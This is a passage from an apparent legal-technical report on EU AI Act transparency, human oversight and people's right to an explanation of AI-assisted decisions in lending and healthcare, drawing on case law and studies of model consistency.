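In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) put 3,380 benchmark questions to a small language model at temperature zero. Restarting the program changed 25% of the output texts, but only 1.38% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Sending the same questions in a different order switched 1.72% of the answers, while overall accuracy stayed within one percentage point. Changes were concentrated where the model's preferred tokens were only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Batch-invariant software eliminated the changes but made the model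 about 4% slower. Xin and colleagues found a similar rate on school mathematics problems, where a change in server load alone altered 33 of 1,319 answers (2.5%).

These were general questions with short, checkable answers. Clinical work can give a system more ways to differ. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models as clinical agents that could order tests and medication. The test environment was built on real, de-identified patient records, and each of 50 tasks was run five times. In tasks where an agent placed any order, two runs of the same task produced different orders 8% to 33% of the time at a temperature close to zero, depending on the model, and 29% to 78% of the time at temperature 0.7. The rate can exceed 50% because an agent has more than two possible actions.

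Some differences would matter to a patient. In 28 of 43 tasks, the larger model at the higher temperature produced a different coded value, dose or test across the five runs. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score missed much of the variation, since in 22 of the 43 tasks it recorded a failure on every run even though the orders changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that none of their rates generalise, and both models had fewer than ten billion parameters and ran in a compressed form.

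When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its wording varies much more than its meaning. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that small models at temperature 0.2 repeated their exact text in only 11% to 26% of comparisons, while similarity of meaning stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical. That is reassuring for general advice, but two texts can score as very similar and still differ in one dose. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (Lee, 2026) tested three commercial models at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash often repeated itself word for word, while GPT-4.1 varied its wording but kept the meaning stable.

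In finance, *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested models on questions about company filings, client summaries and database queries. At temperature zero, two models with seven or eight billion parameters gave identical output in all 16 runs, while one with 120 billion did so in only 12.5% of runs. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better. They work for IBM, which makes one of the two small models, and they did not test their example of a credit decision. Rane's model was even smaller, yet its text often changed, so small size alone does not make a model repeatable.

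The best recent models do well on repeated easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models simple text and picture tasks. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and right on all four tries at the same question 94% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. A lender should therefore also test whether rewording an applicant's file changes the result. The study measured whether answers were correct, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score zero despite being consistent.

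In an extreme case reported by Han, a small language model at temperature zero gave identical output every time for 32 real credit applications, but this consistency was useless because the model approved all of them, including 12 that the older scoring model had denied.

### When storing the output is enough

A stored output shows what the system recommended and, with the rest of the log, whether staff followed it. That is enough for many appeals. If a bank refused a loan because it had recorded the wrong income, the borrower mainly wants a new decision based on the correct income, and the bank can make one with its current system.

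A replay is necessary when the dispute is about the old system itself. An auditor may doubt that the logged score came from the documented version, or may want to know whether the bank would still have refused the applicant if the income had been correct. An authority testing for discrimination may need to rerun the decision with only an applicant's sex or age changed. Each of these checks requires running the old version, which is why Han argues for keeping a complete executable copy.

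Rerunning a case once shows little when the system uses a language model, because the output can vary between runs. If the system refused an applicant and approves the same file a week later, either result could be the unusual one. Running the case 100 times would be more informative. If 90 runs ended in approval, the applicant would learn that the refusal was largely bad luck. An exact replay would not show this, because it would only repeat the refusal.

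Khatchadourian and Franco set a stricter standard by treating word-for-word repetition as an audit requirement. They quote the phrase "consistent and traceable decision-making" from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, but this phrase does not require identical text. For a lender, it makes more sense to require the same decision, amount and main reasons each time and let the wording vary.

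A hospital or bank that expects to need exact replays also has to switch on repeatable output before it makes the first decision. Batch-invariant software makes future runs repeatable, but it cannot recover a decision made on an ordinary server, where the result may have depended on other customers' requests in the same batch that nobody recorded.

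## What staff must be able to understand

A nurse or loan officer has to decide within minutes whether to follow the system's output, while an investigator may replay the decision months later. Articles 13 and 14 set the provider's duties towards the nurse or loan officer, and Article 26 sets the deployer's.

### What the provider must tell the deployer

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13(1) requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The type and degree of transparency required depend on the duties that providers and deployers have under the Act. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), a paper on the draft law, calls this approach compliance-oriented. A loan officer needs to know enough to notice when a score looks wrong and to act on it, but may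 not need to know how the provider trained the model.

Under Article 13(2), the system must come with instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, they should be in a language that deployers easily understand and, where appropriate, include examples of the system's limitations. Under the recital, the information should also help organisations choose the right system, which is possible only if a hospital can read it before buying.

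Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents of the instructions. The examples in the table are for an imaginary tool that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays.

| Point | What the instructions must cover | Qualifier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Contact details of the provider and any EU representative | "where applicable", for the representative | Name and address |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | None | Adults in emergency departments |
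| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | None | More errors with portable scanners |
| (b)(iii) | Foreseeable risks, including from misuse | None | Staff discharge a patient because the tool found nothing |
| (b)(iv) | Technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining the output | "where applicable" | The tool highlights the suspicious area |
| (b)(v) | Performance for specific groups | "when appropriate" | Error rates by age |
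| (b)(vi) | Input requirements or information about the data used | "when appropriate" | Minimum image resolution |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting and using the output | "where applicable" | What a score of 0.7 means |
| (c) | Changes planned before the first conformity assessment | "if any" | Yearly retraining |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | None | How to override a result |
| (e) | Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | None | Update schedule |
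| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret logs | "where relevant" | Key to the log codes |

The phrase "where applicable" qualifies the two points closest to an explanation, (b)(iv) and (b)(vii). A provider could argue that (b)(iv) covers only systems that already have an explanation feature, so the provider of a system without one has nothing to describe. The argument is weaker for (b)(vii), because Article 13(1) requires that deployers be able to interpret the output of every high-risk system.

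The provider first judges when it is "appropriate" to give error rates for particular groups, though an authority may later disagree. If the provider's own tests show that the tool misses pneumonia more often in older patients, the provider would struggle to justify leaving this out, because point (b)(ii) requires it to disclose known circumstances that may affect accuracy, not only when "appropriate".

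*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) criticises the Act for lacking tangible thresholds for transparency. Guidance for companies does not always supply them. For example, one item in the compliance checklist of *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) largely restates Article 13(1).

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) recommends starting from model cards, the short summaries of a model's uses, limits and test results that many developers already publish. Because these usually describe only the model, Schnurr would add an explanation of how the rest of the system processes the data and a list of changes since the last major version. Point (c) does not require providers to list changes they did not plan in advance.

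### What overseers and their employers must do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. The provider must also enable them to override the output "in any particular situation", stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

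Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff and has organisational as well as technical causes. For example, a vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how much time a loan officer has for each file. The provider also only has to enable awareness of the bias, and a nurse who knows about it can still follow a wrong recommendation.

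Under Article 26 in the European Commission's text, deployers must take measures to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an officer who needs a manager's approval for every override will probably override the system less often. Deployers can otherwise organise oversight as they see fit. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

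Deployers must also use the instructions to monitor the system, so vague instructions leave a hospital with little to check performance against. After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and insurers that follow the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meet the general monitoring duty. They must still follow the instructions and appoint competent overseers.

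### Does Article 13 require explainable models?

Lawyers and researchers disagree about what a provider must do to make a system's output interpretable. Some read Article 13 as requiring a model whose workings a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree. Others think a provider may use an opaque model if it adds a tool that explains individual outputs. Still others think good documentation of the system's performance and limits is generally enough.

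The case for interpretable models rests on two passages in the Act. The words "designed and developed" in Article 13(1) concern the system itself and not just its manual, and the aim in recital 72 is that deployers should understand how the system works. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) reports that some participants in the debate expected that transparent models would have to replace black boxes. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued, as a matter of policy, that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

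The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* (2022) objects that such a rule would ban black-box algorithms, including diagnostic ones that find biological relationships too complex for people to interpret. The Act's text also counts against this reading. Article 14 refers to "interpretation tools", which staff would hardly need if they could read every model directly. The Act lists its bans in Article 5, so legislators probably did not mean to ban most neural networks from high-risk uses through a clause on transparency.

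That reference to interpretation tools is the main textual support for requiring an explanation tool. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) takes it to mean explainable AI, the field that develops such tools. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) argues that laws such as the Act implicitly require these tools. Buscemi and colleagues also count explainability among the requirements of Article 13 and would check it using recognised methods for explaining individual outputs. The power to override any particular result also supports this reading, since an overall error rate does not help an officer tell a doubtful score from a sound one.

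However, Article 14 mentions the tools only as an example of what to take into account, and only those "available". The drafting history is mixed. Legislators changed "in particular" in the Commission's 2021 proposal to "for example", and required overseers to "properly" rather than "fully" understand the system. But they also added point (b)(iv) to Article 13, which refers to explaining the output. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) object that the provider decides what an explanation reveals, and that nobody outside checks whether it is accurate.

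Schnurr most clearly supports the documentation reading. Schnurr holds that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally satisfy Article 13, and that interpretable models or explanation tools are necessary only where analysis of a particular field shows they are needed. The research project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, and from regulators. Two studies of the draft Act with no apparent financial interest of that kind reached similar conclusions. Panigutti and colleagues found that the draft neither required explainable AI nor banned black boxes. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) thought that making output interpretable did not necessarily mean explaining it in the computer scientist's sense.

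Article 13(2) already requires a manual, which weakens this reading. If a manual were always enough, the separate duty in Article 13(1) to design a transparent system would add very little.

Documentation is probably the minimum for every system, and whether a provider must do more depends on how staff can check the output. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and judge independently whether it shows pneumonia. A loan officer given a score calculated from 300 variables has no comparable way to check it, so the argument for explaining each score is much stronger.

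### Do explanations improve human decisions?

People who argue for explanation tools assume that the tools improve human oversight of AI. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor, examines this assumption.

The best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, JAMA, 2023), predates the Act. The researchers gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw only AI predictions, and the rest also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model. In some cases the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely just because a patient was 80 or older.

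Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The normal model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clinicians could not examine a real patient, and heatmaps are only one kind of explanation, but the study tested the situation in which oversight matters most, when the AI is wrong.

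*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by Nicolson and colleagues, tested a different kind of explanation and also found little benefit on average. Sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation. The further improvement from the explanation was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it.

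Training does not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had completed AI training to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

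Bank staff may ignore AI advice rather than rely on it too much. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. An EU Policy Lab (2024) article on the same project reports that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. If they were mostly following their own biases, warning them about automation bias would have helped little.

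These results come from comparing kinds of advice, not kinds of explanation, so they do not show whether giving a reason for each recommendation would have helped. Reasons might matter most in borderline applications, since a case study of consumer lending by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found that human judgement is particularly important in ambiguous cases.

Even an accurate explanation can mislead a careful reader. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A common explanation method gives each fact about the patient a number showing how far it raised or lowered the prediction. For a 43-year-old patient, the number for age is −0.22, while for 53-year-olds it is about zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk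 if this patient were older. But in one of the paper's examples, the prediction fell when the patient's age increased and everything else stayed the same. Age also affected how much the other facts counted, which the numbers for age alone did not show.

Günther and colleagues propose that each explanation come with a card stating which conclusions the explanation supports. They leave it to later studies to test whether the cards reduce readers' mistakes.

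A hospital or bank therefore cannot assume that oversight works just because a trained person reads an explanation before confirming each result. It needs to measure how often staff catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is difficult in ordinary work because the right answer is often unknown. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. In a training exercise, the bank can mix in outputs it knows are wrong and count how many the loan officers reject. It can also have them record their own view before they see the score, which makes it easier to tell when the system has changed their minds. The Act does not expressly require either measure.

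### Two sets of instructions for the same tool

Staff can learn from good instructions when to be suspicious, before they see any result. Suppose the provider of the pneumonia tool tested it on 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom had pneumonia. Its instructions might read: "Accuracy: 94%. Performance may vary between patients. Always use clinical judgement." A doctor can't work out from this which results to double-check, though all of it may be true. The same test results are much more useful when the provider breaks them down by age.

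| Age | Patients | With pneumonia | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of cleared patients who had pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 6,000 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 280 (5%) | 0.4% |
| 65 to 79 | 3,000 | 350 | 35 (10%) | 159 (6%) | 1.4% |
| 80 or over | 1,000 | 250 | 60 (24%) | 60 (8%) | 8% |

The tool made 614 errors in 10,000 cases, so the 94% figure is correct. But among the oldest patients, it missed almost a quarter of pneumonia cases, and about one in twelve of the patients it cleared had pneumonia. The provider could add a plain instruction: "Do not use a negative result from the tool to rule out pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over."

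The hospital can teach that rule to new staff and display it whenever the tool clears an older patient. It can also check its own records for whether the tool misses more than 24% of cases in that age group. The figures in the last column depend on how common pneumonia was among the patients tested, so the instructions should also state how common it was. In a hospital where more of the older patients have pneumonia, a clear result would be even less reassuring.

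## The affected person's right to an explanation

The Act requires deployers to tell many patients and loan applicants that a high-risk system is involved and, after some harmful decisions, to explain the decision on request. Patients and applicants never see the provider's instructions for use, which nurses and loan officers can consult.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation. Borrowers already have similar rights under the GDPR and the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, and Article 86 applies only where those laws don't already provide the right. There is no case law on Article 86 yet, so court rulings on the GDPR are the best guide to what an explanation must contain.

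### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, part of the Commission's online edition of the Act, sets several conditions for the right to an explanation, and a request must meet all of them.

First, the deployer must have taken a decision. A bank that refuses a loan has done so. The position is less clear when a credit bureau runs the scoring system and sells the bank only the score. The bureau uses the system, which probably makes it the deployer, but the bank takes the decision. The bank could argue that it only bought a score and never used an AI system under its own authority. On a strict reading, the applicant would then have nobody to ask for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has closed a very similar gap in the GDPR, but it has not ruled on this one.

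The decision must also be based on the system's output. It does not have to be automatic, so a bank cannot avoid giving an explanation by having a loan officer sign every refusal. Recital 171 of the Act is narrower and covers decisions based "mainly" on the output. Lenders will probably cite that word when an officer has weighed the score alongside payslips and an interview.

The right applies only if the system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than the safety systems for critical infrastructure in point 2. It does not apply if the provider has validly used the Article 6(3) exemption, though credit-scoring systems can hardly qualify for that exemption.

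Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR uses the same phrase about significant effects, and its recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The words "they consider" make the person's own view count, so a bank cannot withhold an explanation because it thinks the refusal did no harm. The applicant probably still has to point to a right, which is easier for someone who suspects discrimination than for someone whose only complaint is that they didn't get a car loan.

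### What the deployer must explain

The bank in the earlier loan example would give a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision by saying that a scoring system estimated the risk of default at 8.4%, that the bank refuses any loan with an estimated risk above 6%, and that an officer confirmed the result.

The explanation should also include which facts about the applicant counted most, although the article does not spell this out. Under recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A bank could argue that the "main elements" are just the refusal and its ground, insufficient creditworthiness, but an applicant can do nothing with that. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide on the Austrian social affairs ministry's website, also notes that people often need an explanation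 before they can claim compensation or go to court.

Article 86 entitles the applicant only to an explanation. It does not require the bank to hand over the logs or technical documentation, rerun the case or reconsider its decision. It also sets no deadline, whereas the GDPR normally gives organisations one month to answer a request. An applicant who hears nothing can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85.

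Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, to tell those people that the system is being used. The duty applies even if nobody asks for the notice or suffers harm, so a bank must also notify successful applicants. According to recital 93, the notice should state the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation. The article does not specify when deployers must give the notice. The easiest solution would be a sentence on the application form, which would reach people before the decision.

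### The gap for patients

Both duties apply only to systems listed in Annex III, so many patients are not covered. Suppose the pneumonia tool from the previous section finds nothing on the X-ray of an 82-year-old man, a doctor sends him home, and he returns two days later seriously ill. The tool is a medical device and is high-risk only through Annex I. The Act therefore does not require the hospital to tell him that it used the tool or to explain what part the tool played.

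If the same emergency department had used an AI system to decide how long he could wait, he would have both rights, because Annex III lists emergency triage. He would also have them against a health insurer that used AI to set his premium. The difference depends on which uses Annex III lists, regardless of how badly a mistake could hurt him.

The GDPR also entitles the patient to a copy of his medical records, and national law requires doctors to inform patients. But the records may not mention the tool, and a doctor can describe the diagnosis without knowing why the tool missed the pneumonia. The GDPR's right to an explanation will seldom help him, because it covers automated decisions and a doctor normally makes the diagnosis.

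### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

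Credit bureaus long argued that these rules did not concern them, because their customers made the decisions. The CJEU examined that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

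The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges' most persuasive reason was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit bureau would not have to explain anything, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally lacks the information.

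This kind of scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

The judgment also exposes a weakness in Article 86, which requires the deployer to explain the decision. A bank that deploys a scoring system it bought may know as little about the score as the banks in the SCHUFA case did, unless its contract obliges the supplier to help.

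It remains unclear how much a human must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The SCHUFA ruling deals with a credit bureau that sends a score to another company. When a bank calculates its own score and an officer signs the refusal, no third party is involved, so the ruling's reasoning applies less clearly. An applicant could still argue that the refusal is solely automated if the officer follows the score in nearly every case.

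### Why a formula is not enough

The second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved, but the company claimed a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had told CK too little. For instance, the company had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

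CK then tried to have the 2019 decision enforced. The Vienna court handling her case appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. According to the expert, this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have had to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

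The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The company could not refuse to explain its method by saying it was too complicated.

This follows from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view and contest the decision. If CK had received a formula with 300 coefficients, she might have recalculated her score with a statistician's help, but she would still have had to work out which facts had hurt her and whether any were wrong. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Companies can use explanation algorithms to find such alternatives, though the answers are not always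 reliable.

Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the profile that led to the refusal differed from the favourable result it had sent to CK. A company therefore cannot meet the duty by describing its scoring method in general terms if it did not follow that method in the case at hand.

The judgment does less to help people check whether an explanation is true. CK can see her data and correct mistakes in it, but she cannot confirm that a different address would have changed her score by as much as the company says. She would need an authority or a court with access to the system to check that.

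### Trade secrets

Companies can still rely on trade secrets, but they no longer make the final decision about what to withhold. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally ruled out access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

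This process is slow for the applicant. The company can refuse to disclose the details at first, and no one independent looks at them until the applicant complains or sues. In CK's case, the authority issued its order before October 2019, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later, in February 2025.

Article 86 does not mention trade secrets, but it allows exceptions under other EU or national law, and a deployer might try to use trade secret law as one. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a court is unlikely to accept a blanket refusal, since Article 86 requires less technical detail than CK's expert asked for.

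### What national courts did in 2026

Courts in Austria and Germany have since limited who can ask for an explanation. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on a man's request to a credit bureau. A mail-order company had looked up his credit score in 2019, and a poor score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside a lower court's judgment that this possibility was enough, because nobody had established that the company took a specific decision about him or what effect any such decision had.

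Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the full judgments. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must hear the cases again. But under the Federal Court's reasoning, if a person's score decided whether they got a contract, SCHUFA must tell them how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. The judges doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

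It is hard for people to prove that the score was decisive when they cannot see how the bank decides, so the German judges made it easier. Courts should presume that the score caused the refusal if SCHUFA sent it to the company and the refusal followed shortly afterwards, as the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. According to Rijo, the judgments name six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof.

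Hubrig welcomes the presumption but criticises the rest, because people get a full explanation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. The courts have a fair textual argument, since Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decisions under Article 22. However, the provision requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", which leaves room for explaining other scores. Such an explanation would matter to someone who wants to repair a bad score before applying for a mortgage.

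In November 2025, the Commission also proposed turning the prohibition in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. The proposal would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the Omnibus on the AI Act, which did not change Article 22.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

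Since 20 November 2026, many borrowers have had a right that is easier to use, under Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225). It applies when a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The processing need not be the sole basis for the decision, so the applicant does not have to prove how closely the loan officer followed the score.

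The borrower can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Article 86 does not include a right to a review. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant about the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

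The directive mainly covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. As a directive, it works through national law, so borrowers depend on how well their country has implemented it. Hubrig notes that Germany brought a new provision on scoring into force on the same day.

### Which right applies

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. The table shows how this would probably work once Article 86 is fully in effect.

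| Decision | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website automatically refuses a €5,000 loan | Yes | Yes | Adds little |
| Officer refuses the same loan, with the score as one factor among several | Probably not | Yes | Adds little |
| Officer refuses a mortgage mainly because of the score | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Insurer automatically sets a health premium | Yes | No | Adds little |
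| Underwriter sets the premium mainly from an AI estimate | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Nurse follows an AI triage system and makes a patient wait | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Doctor relies on an AI diagnostic device under Annex I | Probably not | No | No |

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, has argued that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right. That is largely true of automatic refusals. Article 86 matters more where a person formally takes the decision but relies mainly on an AI system, as in the mortgage, premium and triage cases in the table.

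The words "to the extent" also allow a person to combine the rights. If a credit bureau explains a score under the GDPR but not how the bank used it, the applicant could ask the bank to explain that under Article 86.

### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* and the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) both gave 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, as the date the right to an explanation would take effect. The Omnibus then postponed Articles 6 to 27. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside that range, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026.

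The other reading relies on the term "high-risk AI system". Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, but it does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. On this view, no system legally has that status until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A supporter of the literal reading could answer that Annex III itself lists the systems, so a court can recognise a credit-scoring system without Article 6.

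Even then, a lender could invoke the Article 111(2) exemption for older systems, which as worded covers every system in use today. A lender can therefore argue either that its system is not yet high-risk or that, if it is, the exemption covers it.

This defence may be too broad. Taken literally, the exemption would also free high-risk systems from the Article 50 disclosure duties, which Parliament and Council allowed to start in August 2026. A court might therefore confine the exemption to the postponed requirements, in which case Article 86 could already apply. The later date still seems more likely, because it would be odd if banks had to explain the output of high-risk systems more than a year before providers had to make that output interpretable. The Article 26(11) duty to notify people is in Chapter III and clearly starts in December 2027.

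The Commission's online edition of the AI Act, on the AI Act Service Desk, shows no amendment to Article 86 and gives no start date for it, so it does not settle when the article applies.

The Bulgarian case C-806/24 is unlikely to settle the start date either. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86. The Sofia court sent the CJEU 17 questions in November 2024. In the first, published in EUR-Lex's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), it asks whether a consumer may learn how the company generated the invoices and from which parameters. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. It could avoid deciding the start date, because Annex III does not list phone billing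 and the dispute arose before Article 86 could have applied on any reading.

Lenders gain little by waiting for an answer, since the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already apply to most of their refusals.

### Two refusal letters

Both letters below concern the imaginary loan application from March 2028. The first does not meet the standard set in the two CJEU rulings.

> Dear applicant, our automated credit assessment considers more than 300 personal and financial characteristics. It calculates your risk as p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the weighted sum of these characteristics. Your result did not meet our requirements. The weights are a trade secret, so we cannot provide further details.

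The formula is accurate but gives the applicant almost no information. The letter does not say which of her data the bank used, what counted against her or how she can object. The bank also treats its trade secret claim as final, although it would have to submit the weights to an authority or court if she challenged the refusal.

The second letter gives her something to work with.

> Dear Ms Peeters, we have refused your application of 14 March for a loan of €8,000. A scoring system estimated the risk that you would default within a year at 8.4%, and we refuse loans when this estimate is above 6%. A loan officer reviewed your file, had the power to decide differently, and confirmed the refusal. The system used your income (€2,450 a month after tax), your time in your current job, your credit card balance and your payment record from the credit bureau. Your payment record counted most against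 you, because it shows two missed card payments in late 2027. Your card balance, €4,600 out of a limit of €5,000, also raised the estimate. Your income lowered it slightly, and your time in your job made almost no difference. If you had not missed the payments and nothing else had changed, the estimate would have been 5.1%, which is below our limit. With half the card balance it would have been 7.2%, and we would still have refused. If any of this information is wrong, you can reply to this letter to tell us, and we will assess your application again. You can also reply to send us comments or to ask for a review by an employee who was not involved in the decision. If you disagree with our answer, you can complain to the data protection authority.

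Ms Peeters can now check whether she missed two payments, and she knows that reducing her card balance would not have been enough. The bank has not disclosed its formula or exact weights. To write the third paragraph honestly, it had to rerun her application with different data on the version of the system that scored her in March, so it must have kept that version. The 5.1% does not guarantee her a loan next year, when the bank may be using a different model and the missed payments may still be on her record.

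## What explanation methods can show

In its second letter, the bank told Ms Peeters that her payment record counted most against her, and gave the risk it would have estimated without the missed payments. It can work out both by hand if it uses a short scoring formula, but with a complex model it needs an explanation method. This is usually a program that runs the model on many altered versions of her application and infers the reasons from the results.

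### Splitting a score between income and debt

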